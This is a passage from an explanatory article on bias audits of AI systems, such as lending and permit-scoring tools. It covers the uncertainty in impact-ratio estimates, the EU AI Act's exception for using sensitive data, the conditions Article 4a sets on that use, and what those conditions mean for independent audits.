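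The gap is therefore between 10 and 50 percentage points, and the impact ratio is between 0.29 and 0.80. The auditor can be sure that group B did worse, but can't rule out that the lender barely passes the four-fifths rule. A single estimate of 24 or 30 points would not have shown this uncertainty.

The range narrows when areas are less mixed, or when the lender approves nearly everyone or nearly no one in an area. Auditors usually know only who lives in an area, not who applied, and this adds an error that is not included in the formula. Asking a random sample of applicants about their ethnicity would help with both problems, if enough of them answered.

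### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, an auditor may need a legal exception to use such answers. Data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 created an exception for the companies and public bodies that develop high-risk systems, which it calls "providers". *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that the Act also requires these providers to examine their datasets for bias.

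The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this exception with a broader one, Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. One example in the regulation's preamble is tools that score applications for public permits and licences, which could shut some groups out of public services.

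Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only where it is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this limit in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
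- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

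To use the extension, organisations covered only by it must also be looking for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but the extension doesn't require them to look. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for such bias, but Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the obligations for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as hiring tools, have moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

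The ban on access by other parties could make independent audits difficult. Amsterdam's arrangement with the reporters may offer a way around it, since the city ran their tests itself and gave them only totals for each group. But the reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The deletion rule could also make retrained models harder to check, because developers would have to ask people about their ethnicity again.
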